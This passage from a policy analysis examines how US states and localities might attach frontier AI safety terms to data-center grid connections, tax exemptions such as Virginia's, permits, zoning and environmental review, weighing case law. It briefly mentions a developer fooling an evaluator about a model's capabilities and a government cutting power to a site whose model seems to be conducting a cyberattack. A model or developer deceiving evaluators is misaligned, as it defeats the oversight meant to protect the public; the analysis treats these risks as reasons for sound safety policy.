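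Once someone had checked the operator's claims, the utility or grid operator could offer a compliant site an earlier place in the connection queue, more capacity, a better rate or permission to expand, and could make noncompliant sites the first to lose power in a shortage. Milder penalties like these are useful because a regulator may be reluctant to shut down a site worth billions of dollars over a late report. The Saline contracts already put the data center first in line for cuts, and Hydro-Québec, Ireland and Singapore have special terms for some computing sites, though all for reasons of energy policy.

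Monitoring would have to continue after connection, because a data center can become more dangerous without looking any different. A building that holds a fairly harmless model in March might hold one that is expert at hacking in September. Operators would report new kinds of models, major new customers, large chip upgrades and additional backup power, and auditors would compare those reports with what the site was doing.

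In an emergency, the government could order the power cut at a particular site, for instance if a model there seemed to be carrying out a cyberattack. This is a crude tool, because computers in the same building may also serve a hospital and a bank, and a sudden shutdown could destroy evidence. Officials would need to know beforehand which services depend on which machines. They would also need clear rules on when they could act, a time limit and a later review, since a government could easily abuse the authority to switch off a company's computers.

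The scheme's main weakness is that electricity is easier to get than advanced chips. A developer can install its own gas turbines, divide its work among several sites, move abroad, or describe frontier training as ordinary cloud computing. Dangerous models may also become small enough to run without a large data center. Energy regulators may lack authority over what computers are used for, and companies would lobby for thresholds so high that the rules covered almost nobody. Rules that force operators to identify their customers could also help a government spy on those customers.

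Grid conditions would therefore work best as a backup to direct regulation and testing. They have some value in that role because they would fail for different reasons. A developer might fool an evaluator about what its model can do, but it would still need a gigawatt of power, and it would be hard to hide a large gas plant built to supply it.

### A clause in a county ban

Another suggestion depends on public attention, which Horn wants to avoid. Hundreds of local governments are passing pauses and bans, and someone worried about AI could ask a friendly county commissioner to add a line to one forbidding companies to ship untested models to the county. Supporters could also add such a line to a state ballot measure, since even a failed measure would introduce many voters to the idea.

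The clause has almost no chance of working as law. A county has no laboratory for testing models and cannot stop them at its border, and the rule would probably end up in court. But the aim is to start a public argument about what counts as an "untested model", and a lawsuit might help. The clause is also not strictly a safety condition, because a county that bans data centers offers companies nothing in return for testing.

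A common objection to safety advocates joining local campaigns is that they and the residents want different things. Moving a data center to another county helps a resident who dislikes the noise, but it doesn't help someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI, and it may leave them worse off if the data center goes somewhere with weaker laws. A county that bans data centers also gives up the tax revenue and any chance to influence how one operates.

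The campaigns described earlier were mostly about local harms, which supports the objection more than the usual reply to it. That reply is that many people oppose AI because they fear for their jobs or resent the power of technology companies, and they fight data centers because a local vote is the only power they have. Brookings found some support for this view.

The objection applies more to the bans than to the clause. If a county is going to pass a ban anyway, adding the clause will not drive away any more data centers. It could still harm the residents who campaigned for the ban, by giving a developer another reason to sue and a judge another reason to be skeptical.

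### Conditions as a fallback

The AI Now Institute also prefers bans to conditions. Its toolkit, written by Kate Brennan and Alli Finn, is mainly for "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data-center construction. The institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes conditions only in case Congress cannot prohibit data centers there altogether.

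Under those terms, public research institutions would own and run the data centers and use them for public research, including work on alternatives to ever-larger AI models. Banned uses would include weapons research, predictive policing and immigration enforcement. Renewable sources would have to supply the power around the clock. Projects that used local water or regional power lines would need state and local approval, and Congress would require payments to replace the property and sales taxes that don't apply on federal land.

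Under this proposal, no private company could own a data center on federal land, so a frontier developer such as OpenAI could not get a site even by agreeing to have its models tested. The list of forbidden uses concerns AI, but it restricts what people do with the computers and would not require anyone to check whether a model is dangerous.

The AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* would attach conditions to existing grants, loans, tax breaks and fast permits, and it warns against using them to justify new subsidies. Companies would pay the full cost of their power supply, hire local staff and give up diesel generators. They could not pay any executive more than $5 million a year until Congress had passed comprehensive protections against harm from data centers. The conditions do not include testing frontier models.

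AI safety advocates could learn more from how AI Now would enforce its terms. The government would verify compliance itself rather than take a company's word for it, checking promised jobs against wage records from unemployment insurance and electricity costs against audited bills. A company that fell short would automatically repay part of its benefit, in proportion to the shortfall. A company that repeatedly fell short would lose its support, repay the money with interest and become ineligible for more.

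AI Now would also apply limits and penalties to a parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so that a company could not escape them by creating a new subsidiary for each site. At Saline, this would cover Oracle and its subsidiary but not OpenAI, which is only a customer. AI Now also wants a public database naming the companies behind each project, including operators or end users, from which officials could at least learn that OpenAI was involved.

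Both the AI Now Institute and IFP cite the CHIPS Act, but AI Now is less impressed by it. Its researchers point out that many of the act's conditions were not legally binding and did not survive implementation. They do praise its rule against certain research and licensing with "foreign entities of concern", because a company that breaks it may have to repay its entire subsidy. Advocates of safety conditions should likewise insist on a binding term with a stated penalty.

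AI Now's methods of checking compliance would be harder to copy for AI safety conditions. Employers already file wage records for other purposes, but no similar record shows whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The government would need to test the model or find someone else to do it.

### The search for a state bill

No state bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to make frontier AI safety a condition of a data-center incentive or permit, even though states grant many of the tax breaks and regulate many of the utilities involved. Surveys of state bills all suggest that legislators have focused on other issues. A survey that sorts bills by subject can miss a single clause in a long bill, however, so such a condition may exist.

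Bloomberg Tax's *States Target Data Center Tax Breaks With Rollbacks, Guardrails* (2026) counted at least 27 bills in 14 states that would end data-center tax incentives or attach stricter energy, water and construction requirements to them. Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* found that state legislators were much more interested in data centers as physical installations than in what their computers were used for. In Congress, by contrast, at least 13 of 43 data-center bills mentioned artificial intelligence in their titles.

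One explanation is that states can regulate frontier developers directly. California did so in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks whether or not they have a data center in the state. Horn considers such laws too dependent on courts and enforcement to achieve much, but a legislator who can pass one has less need to attach the same requirement to a tax break.

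Disclosure would be the easiest condition to add to the laws states are already passing. NCEL (2026), a network of state legislators who work on environmental issues, describes a new Nebraska law, LB 1010, that requires data centers to report their water and energy use each year to a state department and a legislative committee. Another state could copy that law and also require data centers to report which frontier developers use the site and whether they train models there.

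## Can a state write AI safety terms into a tax break?

A state can probably attach AI safety terms to a tax break if the legislature puts them in the statute and they cover only what happens at the data center that gets the break. Company-wide terms would do more for safety but would be easier to challenge. No American court appears to have ruled on either kind, so the best guides are older cases about pork, ethanol, timber and labor unions.

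Plenty of states have a tax break to work with. At least 38 offered data-center incentives by June 2026, according to Thomson Reuters. In February, Miller (2026), in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, counted 37 for the National Conference of State Legislatures, and all 37 offered at least an exemption from sales and use tax. (Use tax is the equivalent of sales tax for goods that a buyer brings in from another state.)

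### How the exemption works in Virginia

Virginia is the world's largest data-center market. Its statute lets a company buy servers, cooling equipment and backup generators tax-free if it signs an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), a state agency, and promises to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs. The jobs must pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. In areas with above-average unemployment and poverty, $70 million and ten jobs are enough. The state tax department issues the exemption certificate once both parties sign.

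The company gets the exemption before proving that it qualifies, and it generally has three years to reach the investment and job targets. If it misses them, it loses the exemption and must repay everything it saved, with interest.

After that deadline the state gives up most of its power over the company. The standard contract, the Virginia Economic Development Partnership's *Memorandum of Understanding*, requires annual reports for as long as the company uses the exemption, but bars the state from using their contents to change or revoke it. A company that fails to file can lose the exemption from then on, but it keeps what it has already saved. These terms are reasonable for a condition about construction, since the building exists by the deadline, but they would suit AI safety badly, because the most dangerous model at a site might arrive in the eighth year. A safety term would need its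 own reports and penalty for as long as the tax break lasts.

The exemption runs until 2035. A company can extend it to 2040 by investing $35 billion and creating 1,000 jobs, or to 2050 with $100 billion and 2,500 jobs. These extensions would be a good place to add a safety term, because only the largest builders can qualify and they are asking the state for up to 15 more years of relief.

The tax break has become far more expensive than legislators expected. When they renewed it in 2016, they expected it to cost $56.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) puts the cost to state and local governments at $1.29 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025. Those totals come from the companies, and the state did not check them. They equal about 5.9%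 of the price of the exempt equipment, so a company that bought $10 billion of chips and servers would save about $585 million.

Officials disagree about what the state gets in return. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that the exemption brought in 22 cents of state tax revenue for each dollar companies saved from fiscal 2021 through 2025, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP) modeled a return of $1.70 in revenue per dollar. The auditors left out local taxes, which make up about two-thirds of VEDP's total and account for much of the gap. VEDP also counts revenue from data centers that would have come to Virginia anyway.

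These costs have made legislators more willing to change the terms. In February 2026, the Virginia Senate proposed ending the exemption, while the House of Delegates wanted to extend it with new restrictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). The two chambers kept the exemption and imposed a temporary tax on data centers' electricity use, which will raise up to $600 million a year. Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) notes that a legislative subcommittee is still studying the exemption and must make recommendations by December 15, 2026. Ohio went further in May, when its governor announced that the state would stop considering new applications while it studied data centers' effects, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure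 as States Reassess Costs* (2026).

### Adding a term to the statute

As in Michigan, most states' tax breaks already come with conditions. Miller found that 32 of the 37 states required a minimum investment, ranging from $5 million to $500 million. Bernard notes that Michigan's 2024 law also requires a data center to pay an electricity rate that covers any costs it would otherwise impose on other customers. In Minnesota, a refurbished data center must have "enhanced security" to qualify, according to the state's Department of Revenue. The department lists this as a feature of the building, along with fire suppression and backup power, so it probably means guards and locks more than protection for model weights.

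An agency would have trouble adding an AI safety term by itself. Under Virginia's statute, VEDP must write agreements about investment and jobs, and a company could argue that a model-testing clause exceeded that authority. Ohio's Tax Credit Authority has more discretion because it can grant a full or partial exemption. In many states, however, the tax break is "virtually automatic" for a facility that qualifies, according to the Bloomberg Government opinion piece *AI Boom Should Prompt States to Rein in Data Center Tax Losses* (2025). Officials there have nothing to negotiate, so the legislature would have to write a term precise enough for a tax department to apply.

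The legislature should also explain why it wants the term. State constitutions commonly require public spending to serve a public purpose, and Virginia's agreement names tax revenue and economic activity as that purpose. A company could argue that testing models for biological risks has nothing to do with either. Legislators could preempt that argument by declaring in the statute that protecting residents from dangerous AI is a second purpose of the tax break.

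Virginia might be able to apply a new safety term to companies that already have the exemption. A state that changes a deal after signing it usually risks a lawsuit under the US Constitution's Contracts Clause, which limits states' power to impair contracts. But VEDP's standard agreement says that later changes to the relevant law "will be read into" it. Companies could still argue that they agreed to changes in the tax rules, not to supervision of their models, but their case would be weaker than if the contract had promised fixed terms.

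Virginia also has a partial way to reach the frontier developer. The Virginia Economic Development Partnership's *Memorandum of Understanding* for data centers that rent out space requires a tenant that wants the exemption to sign a certificate accepting the agreement's terms for tenants, including repayment. A tenant may have to repay even if it did its own part, because the targets apply to the landlord and tenants as a group. If a safety term worked the same way, every company in the building would have a reason to make sure the developer complied.

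However, the certificate covers companies that occupy space. If the Saline Township project were in Virginia, Oracle would sign as the tenant, but OpenAI would probably not sign anything unless it also rented space or the legislature extended the requirement to large computing customers. The legislature could extend it by denying the exemption on any equipment that a frontier developer uses without signing.

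### Free speech

A state can choose not to offer a tax break, but it cannot offer one on the condition that people give up their constitutional rights. This rule, called the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, has long applied to tax breaks. California once offered veterans a property-tax exemption only if they signed a declaration that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court sided with veterans who refused to sign.

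The leading modern case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad but required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court said the government may generally set terms that define what a program pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. It held the requirement unconstitutional because a group cannot profess a belief while spending federal money and disavow it the rest of the time.

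Most AI safety conditions regulate conduct. A developer that guards its model weights or lets an evaluator test a model is not expressing an opinion, so this case would be a weak basis for challenging them. A duty to tell the state which developers use a subsidized site should also survive a challenge, since it covers facts about the program itself. But a state that required developers to declare that advanced AI threatens humanity would be copying the policy the Court struck down.

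A requirement to publish a safety framework is harder to judge, because a framework contains both facts, such as which tests a company runs, and opinions about which dangers are serious. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on their policies toward hate speech, disinformation and other contested subjects. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express views they might prefer to keep private. A developer could make the same argument about a framework, and add that a document about all its models goes well beyond one data center in Virginia.

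The state could avoid most of this problem by requiring a developer to follow a framework it has already published, or one that California's SB 53 requires it to publish. Virginia would then regulate the developer's conduct without requiring it to say anything more. But the developer can weaken its framework if compliance becomes expensive.

A duty to withhold an unsafe model raises a different speech question, because a developer could compare releasing a model to publishing a book. American courts have given computer code some protection as expression but have not settled whether model weights or a chatbot's answers are also protected. This uncertainty matters more when a condition closely resembles a ban on release.

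### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. AI companies would object to safety terms in a state tax break on this ground, since they sell the same models nationwide.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the objection much weaker than it once looked. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law pressured farmers in places like Iowa to rebuild their barns. The Supreme Court upheld it. A state law is not invalid just because it changes how companies behave elsewhere, and the main question is whether it favors the state's own businesses over outsiders.

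A safety term that treated all developers alike would pass that test. Legislators could easily undo this by adding provisions to help the local economy. For example, Virginia might give a bigger exemption to developers that hire Virginia auditors, or take the exemption away from those that also train models in Ohio. Either provision would invite a lawsuit that the safety term alone might not.

The pork case does not fully protect a company-wide term. California's law covered only pork sold in California, but a company-wide term would cover a model that a developer trained in Texas and never offered in Virginia. The Court left open challenges to laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state. Virginia could reply that the developer is connected to the state through its use of a subsidized Virginia data center, and that the developer can avoid the condition by paying the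 ordinary sales tax.

Most of the justices also kept an older test, under which a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. A single state's audit requirement would probably survive this test. If a dozen states each required a different test of the same model, developers would have a stronger argument against the requirements, so a state would be wise to accept an audit that another state or a federal body had already approved.

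### Why "it's our money" may not be enough

A state might argue that it is spending its own money, not regulating anyone. Under the market-participant doctrine, a state acting as a buyer, seller or owner is exempt from some limits that apply when it regulates. For instance, a state that owns a cement plant may sell to its own residents first, although it could not order private plants to do so.

But granting a tax break does not count as participating in a market. In *New Energy Co. of Indiana v. Limbach* (1988), Ohio gave fuel sellers a tax credit for ethanol made in Ohio or in states that gave Ohio's ethanol similar treatment. Ohio argued that it was acting as a market participant, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because only governments set taxes. A tax credit may have the same economic effect as a cash subsidy, but the law treats them differently.

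Virginia could get around that case by replacing the exemption with cash grants, or by leasing state land to data centers. Grants would be harder to pass, since legislators would have to vote openly to pay Google or Oracle hundreds of millions of dollars. The state would also still face *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984). Alaska sold timber from state land on the condition that buyers partly process it in Alaska before shipping it out. Four justices reasoned that a state may set terms in the market where it trades but may not use a contract to control what buyers do afterward. A state that leases land for a data center is trading in the land market. If the state used the lease to restrict which AI models the tenant's customer could release, it would be controlling a business several steps removed from the lease.

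A neutral safety term can survive a challenge over interstate commerce without this doctrine. The doctrine would matter more if Congress displaced state rules on AI, because a related version can protect a state's spending decisions from preemption. The main cases about that version involve labor unions, since federal law leaves states little room to regulate labor relations.

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. The Supreme Court held that the policy was regulation because Wisconsin was punishing the companies for their general conduct. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbor required contractors on that project to accept a labor agreement that banned strikes. The Court allowed this because the agency was acting like any owner who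 wants a job finished on time.

On December 7, 2005, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit struck down a Milwaukee County rule governing how county contractors handled labor relations in all their business. Two days later, it upheld an Illinois law that gave grants to renewable-fuel plants if they accepted a labor agreement for the subsidized project. Jottings By An Employer's Lawyer (2005), a legal blog, noted the contrast. In the second case, *Northern Ill. Chapter of Associated Builders & Contractors, Inc. v. Lavin* (2005), the court warned that conditions on spending can become regulation if they "affect conduct other than the financed project".

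Courts use different tests, as Riojas (2025) discusses in the *Columbia Law Review*. The Third Circuit asks whether the government has a financial stake in the project and whether the condition is narrow enough to protect that stake. Under this test, it upheld a labor condition on a hotel project that Pittsburgh had helped finance with future tax revenue, so conditions on tax-related incentives may sometimes survive. But a strike at the hotel would have hurt the city's finances directly. Virginia could make a similar argument about theft or sabotage of equipment it had subsidized, but would find it much harder to explain how an untested model in Texas threatens its sales-tax revenue.

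### One term, drafted three ways

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails until it has better safeguards. If Virginia's legislature wanted to make the sales-tax exemption conditional on keeping that promise, much would depend on how it worded the condition.

| Wording | Legal risk | What it would miss |
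|---|---|---|
| "Comply with your published safety framework at this site" | Lowest, because the term stays within the subsidized project | Training, testing and release decisions made elsewhere |
| "Comply for any model you train, store or run at this site" | Moderate, because the duty follows the model out of the state | Models that never use the site |
| "Comply everywhere" | Highest, because the state is using one building to supervise the whole company | Only dangers that the framework itself leaves out |

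The first version is easiest to defend because it resembles the Illinois grant for fuel plants. It would work well for security, since Virginia can ask whether the developer protects the models in the building as it promised. It would work badly for testing, because if the developer trained a model in Virginia, skipped the biological test and released the model through a data center in Texas, its lawyers could argue that the breach took place at its California headquarters, not at the Virginia site.

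A "comply everywhere" term would close that gap by ending the developer's Virginia exemption if it skipped the test for any model, wherever the model was trained or released. On $10 billion of equipment, that could mean repaying about $585 million. But the wording looks like the Wisconsin and Milwaukee rules, which used public money to influence everything a company did. If Congress had displaced state AI regulation, a court could easily treat this term the same way. Even without such a law, Virginia would have to defend a penalty for conduct that took place entirely in other states.

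The middle version is probably the best choice for a state that wants more than building security. Like Biden's lease terms, it covers any model that passes through the site. A developer that trained a model at the Virginia site would have to test it before releasing it anywhere. The state could easily explain the connection, since its tax break helped pay for the computers that produced the model. A developer could still avoid the condition by keeping its riskiest models out of Virginia, but then it couldn't use the site for its most important work.

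A legislature could also include both the middle version and the company-wide version as separate clauses, and state that each remains in force if a court strikes down the other. VEDP's standard agreement already has a clause like this for its terms. The state would risk a lawsuit over the company-wide version, but it could keep the middle version if it lost.

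## Can a permit carry AI safety conditions?

AI safety conditions are harder to attach to a permit than to a tax break. A state can choose not to offer a tax break, but a landowner may have a legal right to a permit if the project meets the published standards. The official who issues the permit also has only the powers that a statute grants. Under existing law, a permit could probably carry conditions on a data center's physical security and perhaps on disclosing who uses it. A requirement to open models to testing would be vulnerable to legal challenge in most states unless the company agreed to it in a contract or the state legislature authorized it.

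### When the applicant has a right to build

Some approvals are ministerial, meaning an official must approve any application that meets fixed standards. Others are discretionary, meaning officials use their judgment and can usually attach conditions.

The difference matters in Imperial County, California, which treated approval of a proposed data center as ministerial. *Senate Bill 887*, a summary of a state bill prompted partly by this case, puts the project at 330 megawatts. The city of Imperial sued, arguing that the county had used the wrong procedure, according to *SB 887* (2026), an analysis of the same bill by the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy. If the county was right, its supervisors could not have required model testing.

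Environmental permits leave little more room for AI safety conditions. Michigan's environmental agency judged the backup generators at the Saline Township data center against state air standards. If the agency had added a term about AI models, the developer could have asked a court to remove it, because air-quality law gives the agency no authority over AI.

A county that wants to attach conditions can first change its zoning code so that every data center needs a conditional use permit, a discretionary approval with terms specific to the project. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* recommends this and cites Chandler, Arizona, which bars data centers unless the city explicitly approves them. The institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permitting for Data Centers* notes that a local government can revoke such a permit at any time during the property's life if the owner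 breaks the conditions. Such a permit would suit AI safety better than Virginia's tax agreement, which gives up most of the state's power after a few years.

### What zoning can regulate

Local governments get their zoning power from the state. They have broad authority over local affairs in "home rule" states, but in others, including Virginia, they have only the powers the legislature has granted. Virginia's Loudoun County, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else in the world, said in March 2024 that it had no authority to impose a moratorium because state law requires it to decide each application on its merits, according to the Compute Law Blog. A county that cannot pause data centers would have trouble showing that it has the power to supervise AI models.

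Even a county with broad powers must usually connect its conditions to the effects of the land use. New York's highest court explained the rule in *St. Onge v. Donovan* (1988), a dispute about a house used as a real-estate office. The court said a zoning board may impose conditions on matters such as fences, lighting, noise and safety devices, but may not regulate the details of how a business operates.

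Guards, locks and fences easily pass that test. Disclosure might pass too. A county could argue that it needs to know whether a site will train models or only run them, because the two draw power differently. Model testing looks much more like a detail of the business.

A county could reply that training a frontier model may be dangerous, and that zoning has always covered dangerous activities inside buildings. For example, a county can keep a fireworks factory away from houses or require a chemical plant to have an emergency plan. But a zoning board decides where to put a fireworks factory because it mostly endangers its neighbors. People who live next to a data center are in no more danger from the models trained there than people a thousand miles away.

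### Four Supreme Court cases

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court has limited what governments may demand in exchange for a permit, because otherwise a county could avoid paying by refusing the permit until the owner gave up the property for free.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission demanded that they let the public walk along their beach, partly because the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court found that a path behind the house would not help people on the road see the ocean. It held that a permit condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm it is meant to address, so it must serve a purpose that could have justified refusing the permit.

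*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) limited how much the government can ask for. An Oregon store owner wanted to enlarge her shop and pave its parking lot. The city demanded part of her land for a bicycle path and a public greenway along a creek. These demands were somewhat related to traffic and flooding, but the city had not shown that her project would cause enough of either to justify them. The Court required "rough proportionality" between a condition and the project's effects. The government doesn't need an exact calculation, but it must consider the particular project.

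In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court applied both tests to demands for money and to permit denials that follow an applicant's refusal of a demand. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a county had required a man to pay $23,420 for road improvements before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The county argued that the tests did not apply because the fee was set by legislation, not by an official negotiating a single permit. The Court unanimously disagreed, though it did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of projects must fit each project as closely as a fee set for one permit. A county therefore could not avoid the tests by writing an AI condition into an ordinance that covers all data centers.

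The tests apply only to demands for property, such as land, money or a right to enter. Courts review ordinary restrictions on how someone uses land, such as height or noise limits, more leniently.

Requiring a developer to give evaluators access to its model could count as a demand for property, depending on the kind of access. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and a frontier developer's model weights are among its most valuable secrets. If a county required the developer to hand over the weights, a court would probably apply both tests. A condition that let an evaluator question the model through a secure connection would take much less from the developer and might not count as a demand for property. If the county charged the developer for the evaluation, that would be a demand for money, as in *Koontz*.

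Suppose the legal tests do apply. Safety testing is clearly related to the danger of an unsafe model, so the county could meet the nexus requirement if that danger were a lawful reason to refuse a data center, but under ordinary zoning law it probably isn't. Proportionality would depend on how many models the condition covered. The county might justify testing the models trained in the building, but it could hardly claim that one building was responsible for every model the company makes.

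Drafting the condition as a limit on the building's use would make *Nollan* and *Dolan* less likely to apply. For example, the permit could bar anyone from training a frontier model there unless an outside evaluator has access to the model. This wording also fits a project like Saline better, because Related Digital can refuse to lease to a company that won't allow testing. The condition would still have to survive the state's rule against regulating the details of a business.

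### Why a contract gives more room

A development agreement is a contract between a local government and a builder. The government typically promises not to change the zoning rules for the project for a number of years, and the builder promises things the government could not have required in a permit. For a data center that may take several years to build, protection from a future ban could be very valuable.

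The builder's consent makes a constitutional challenge harder. In *Leroy Land Development v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected a developer's attempt to use *Nollan* to escape obligations it had accepted in a settlement. But the consent has to be voluntary, and a county that threatened to deny an ordinary permit unless the builder agreed to AI terms would risk a lawsuit like *Koontz*. The county would be safer letting the builder choose between an ordinary permit without AI terms and an agreement that includes them in return for an additional benefit.

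A contract can also bind the frontier developer, because the county can insist that the developer sign it too. For example, OpenAI could promise to give an evaluator access to models trained at the site, and the county could end the zoning protection if OpenAI broke that promise.

A development agreement cannot give a county powers that the state has withheld. In California, SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how those developers manage catastrophic risks. Counties there approve development agreements by ordinance, so a company that signed one could still argue that SB 53 cancels its testing clause. The county could reasonably reply that the company accepted the clause voluntarily, but no court appears to have settled the question.

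Counties use development agreements mainly to recover costs. Tooele County, Utah, for example, lists them alongside impact fees as lawful ways to make a data center pay for the roads and public services it needs. A local government that sought an AI safety condition in one would be using it for an unfamiliar purpose, and would probably have to give up some money or local benefits in exchange.

### Is a dangerous model an environmental effect?

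Environmental review can cover a wider range of harms than zoning. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must study the significant environmental effects of projects they carry out, fund or approve. An advocate could argue that a dangerous model is one of a data center's effects.

The most relevant precedent is about fear of a nuclear accident. In 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. When regulators considered letting the undamaged reactor restart, a residents' group argued that NEPA required them to study the psychological harm to neighbors who feared another accident. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that psychological harm can be a health problem, but held that NEPA covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship"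 to a change in the physical environment. The residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, and the Court did not consider risk a physical change.

This rules out an argument based on residents' fear of advanced AI, but does not completely rule out one based on physical damage, such as a water supply poisoned with a model's help. The regulators at Three Mile Island had considered the effects of an actual accident, and the Court did not object.

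The difficulty is that many steps separate a data center from any harm its models cause. A developer has to train the model, decide to release it and fail to prevent its misuse, and then someone has to misuse it, probably in another state. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway would serve, because those were separate projects. An agency could apply the same reasoning to a data center and the models it runs.

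Even a victory would achieve little, because NEPA requires an agency to study harm but not to prevent it. NEPA also applies only when a federal agency is involved, and many data centers on private land need no major federal approval.

State laws can be more powerful. California and New York both require agencies to reduce serious environmental harm where they reasonably can, although officials may still approve a harmful project if they explain why its benefits outweigh the harm. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) covers physical conditions, so social and economic harm is relevant mainly when it is linked to a physical change. New York's law is broader and also covers population patterns and neighborhood character. In *Chinese Staff and Workers Association v. City of New York* (1986), the state's highest court required the city to consider whether a luxury apartment building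 would drive residents and businesses out of Chinatown.

New York also gives its agencies more power than California does to act on what they find. Its regulations let an agency impose conditions reasonably related to the harms identified in an environmental impact statement, while a California agency may use only the powers it has under other laws. If a New York impact statement identified theft of a dangerous model as an effect of a data center, a state agency would at least have an argument for requiring better security. However, the neighborhood cases concern a project's effects on the surrounding area, and a model could do its damage anywhere.

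### What New York and California now require

Neither state's recent measures include terms about the safety of AI models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Executive Order 62 | In force since July 14 | Pauses certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more during a statewide review |
| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | Passed the legislature on June 4, not signed | One-year pause for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, plus permanent rules |
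| California's SB 887 | Signed on September 21 | Ends some exemptions from environmental review and offers faster lawsuits to projects that meet set conditions |

New York's order pauses discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, unless the department had already found the application complete. Local governments can still issue their own permits. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the statewide review must cover energy, water, air quality, noise and unequal effects on disadvantaged communities. The order does not instruct the state to study model theft or sabotage, but safety advocates could ask it to, because the review must include public comment and a hearing.

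Governor Kathy Hochul also told the state's economic development agency to write a guide within 60 days to help local governments negotiate with data-center companies. The suggested topics include community funds, union labor, local hiring and transparency reports. A line about which frontier developers use a site would fit under transparency. The guide is for voluntary negotiations, so adding it would not require a new law.

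The Responsible Data Center Development Act goes further. Besides the pause, it would impose labor standards on many data centers and make large ones pay for programs in the communities that host them. Residents would receive notice of a project's expected energy and water use and its tax incentives before a public hearing. Large data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). On December 2, the bill was still on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

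California's SB 887 is the most useful precedent for AI safety advocates because it offers developers a faster process in exchange for meeting conditions. The first part of the law makes environmental review harder to avoid. It ends "categorical exemptions", which let agencies skip review for types of project that usually do little harm, and applies CEQA to data-center approvals "notwithstanding any other law". This appears to cover projects like the one in Imperial County.

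The second part offers a faster process for lawsuits over environmental review. Opponents of a project often file these suits, and a case can last several years. If a data center meets 11 conditions, the governor can certify it for a process designed to resolve them in about 270 days, according to *SB 887 Would Curb CEQA Exemptions for Data Centers and Expedite Litigation*, the law firm Manatt's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 887* (2026), requires the applicant to pay for its grid connection in advance, store enough clean energy to run the site for four hours at peak demand, and use only carbon-free electricity within five years. The site must also use recycled water, efficient water technology or waterless cooling.

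The legislature could add a twelfth condition requiring every frontier developer that trains models at the site to let an outside body evaluate those models. A company that refused would have a weak case under *Nollan*, because it could still apply through the ordinary process and would lose only a shortcut, not the right to build on its land. The legislature could also decide that model safety matters, whereas a county has to find that authority in its zoning powers. SB 887 requires a state office to develop uniform standards for the existing conditions, and that office could set standards for evaluations too.

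Companies might decide that the shortcut around ordinary environmental review isn't worth the conditions attached to it. The California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy doubted that many data centers would meet them, since large technology companies can afford the ordinary review, although it thought their eagerness to get power quickly might help. Manatt notes that a developer must decide whether to pay for the extra measures before it knows whether anyone will sue. Each new condition makes the deal less attractive, and a safety condition has no effect if no developer accepts it. A legislature that added a safety condition to the existing 11 might therefore have to relax one of the others.

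One existing condition could already help secure a safety commitment. To qualify, a developer must sign a binding agreement with a community group, union, tribe or local government, and the agreement must benefit nearby residents. A community foundation could ask for a safety term in that agreement. Because it is a private organization, the limits on zoning and SB 53's ban on local laws would not apply to it. But the developer can choose whom to negotiate with, and residents may prefer a local benefit, such as a clinic, to a safety term.

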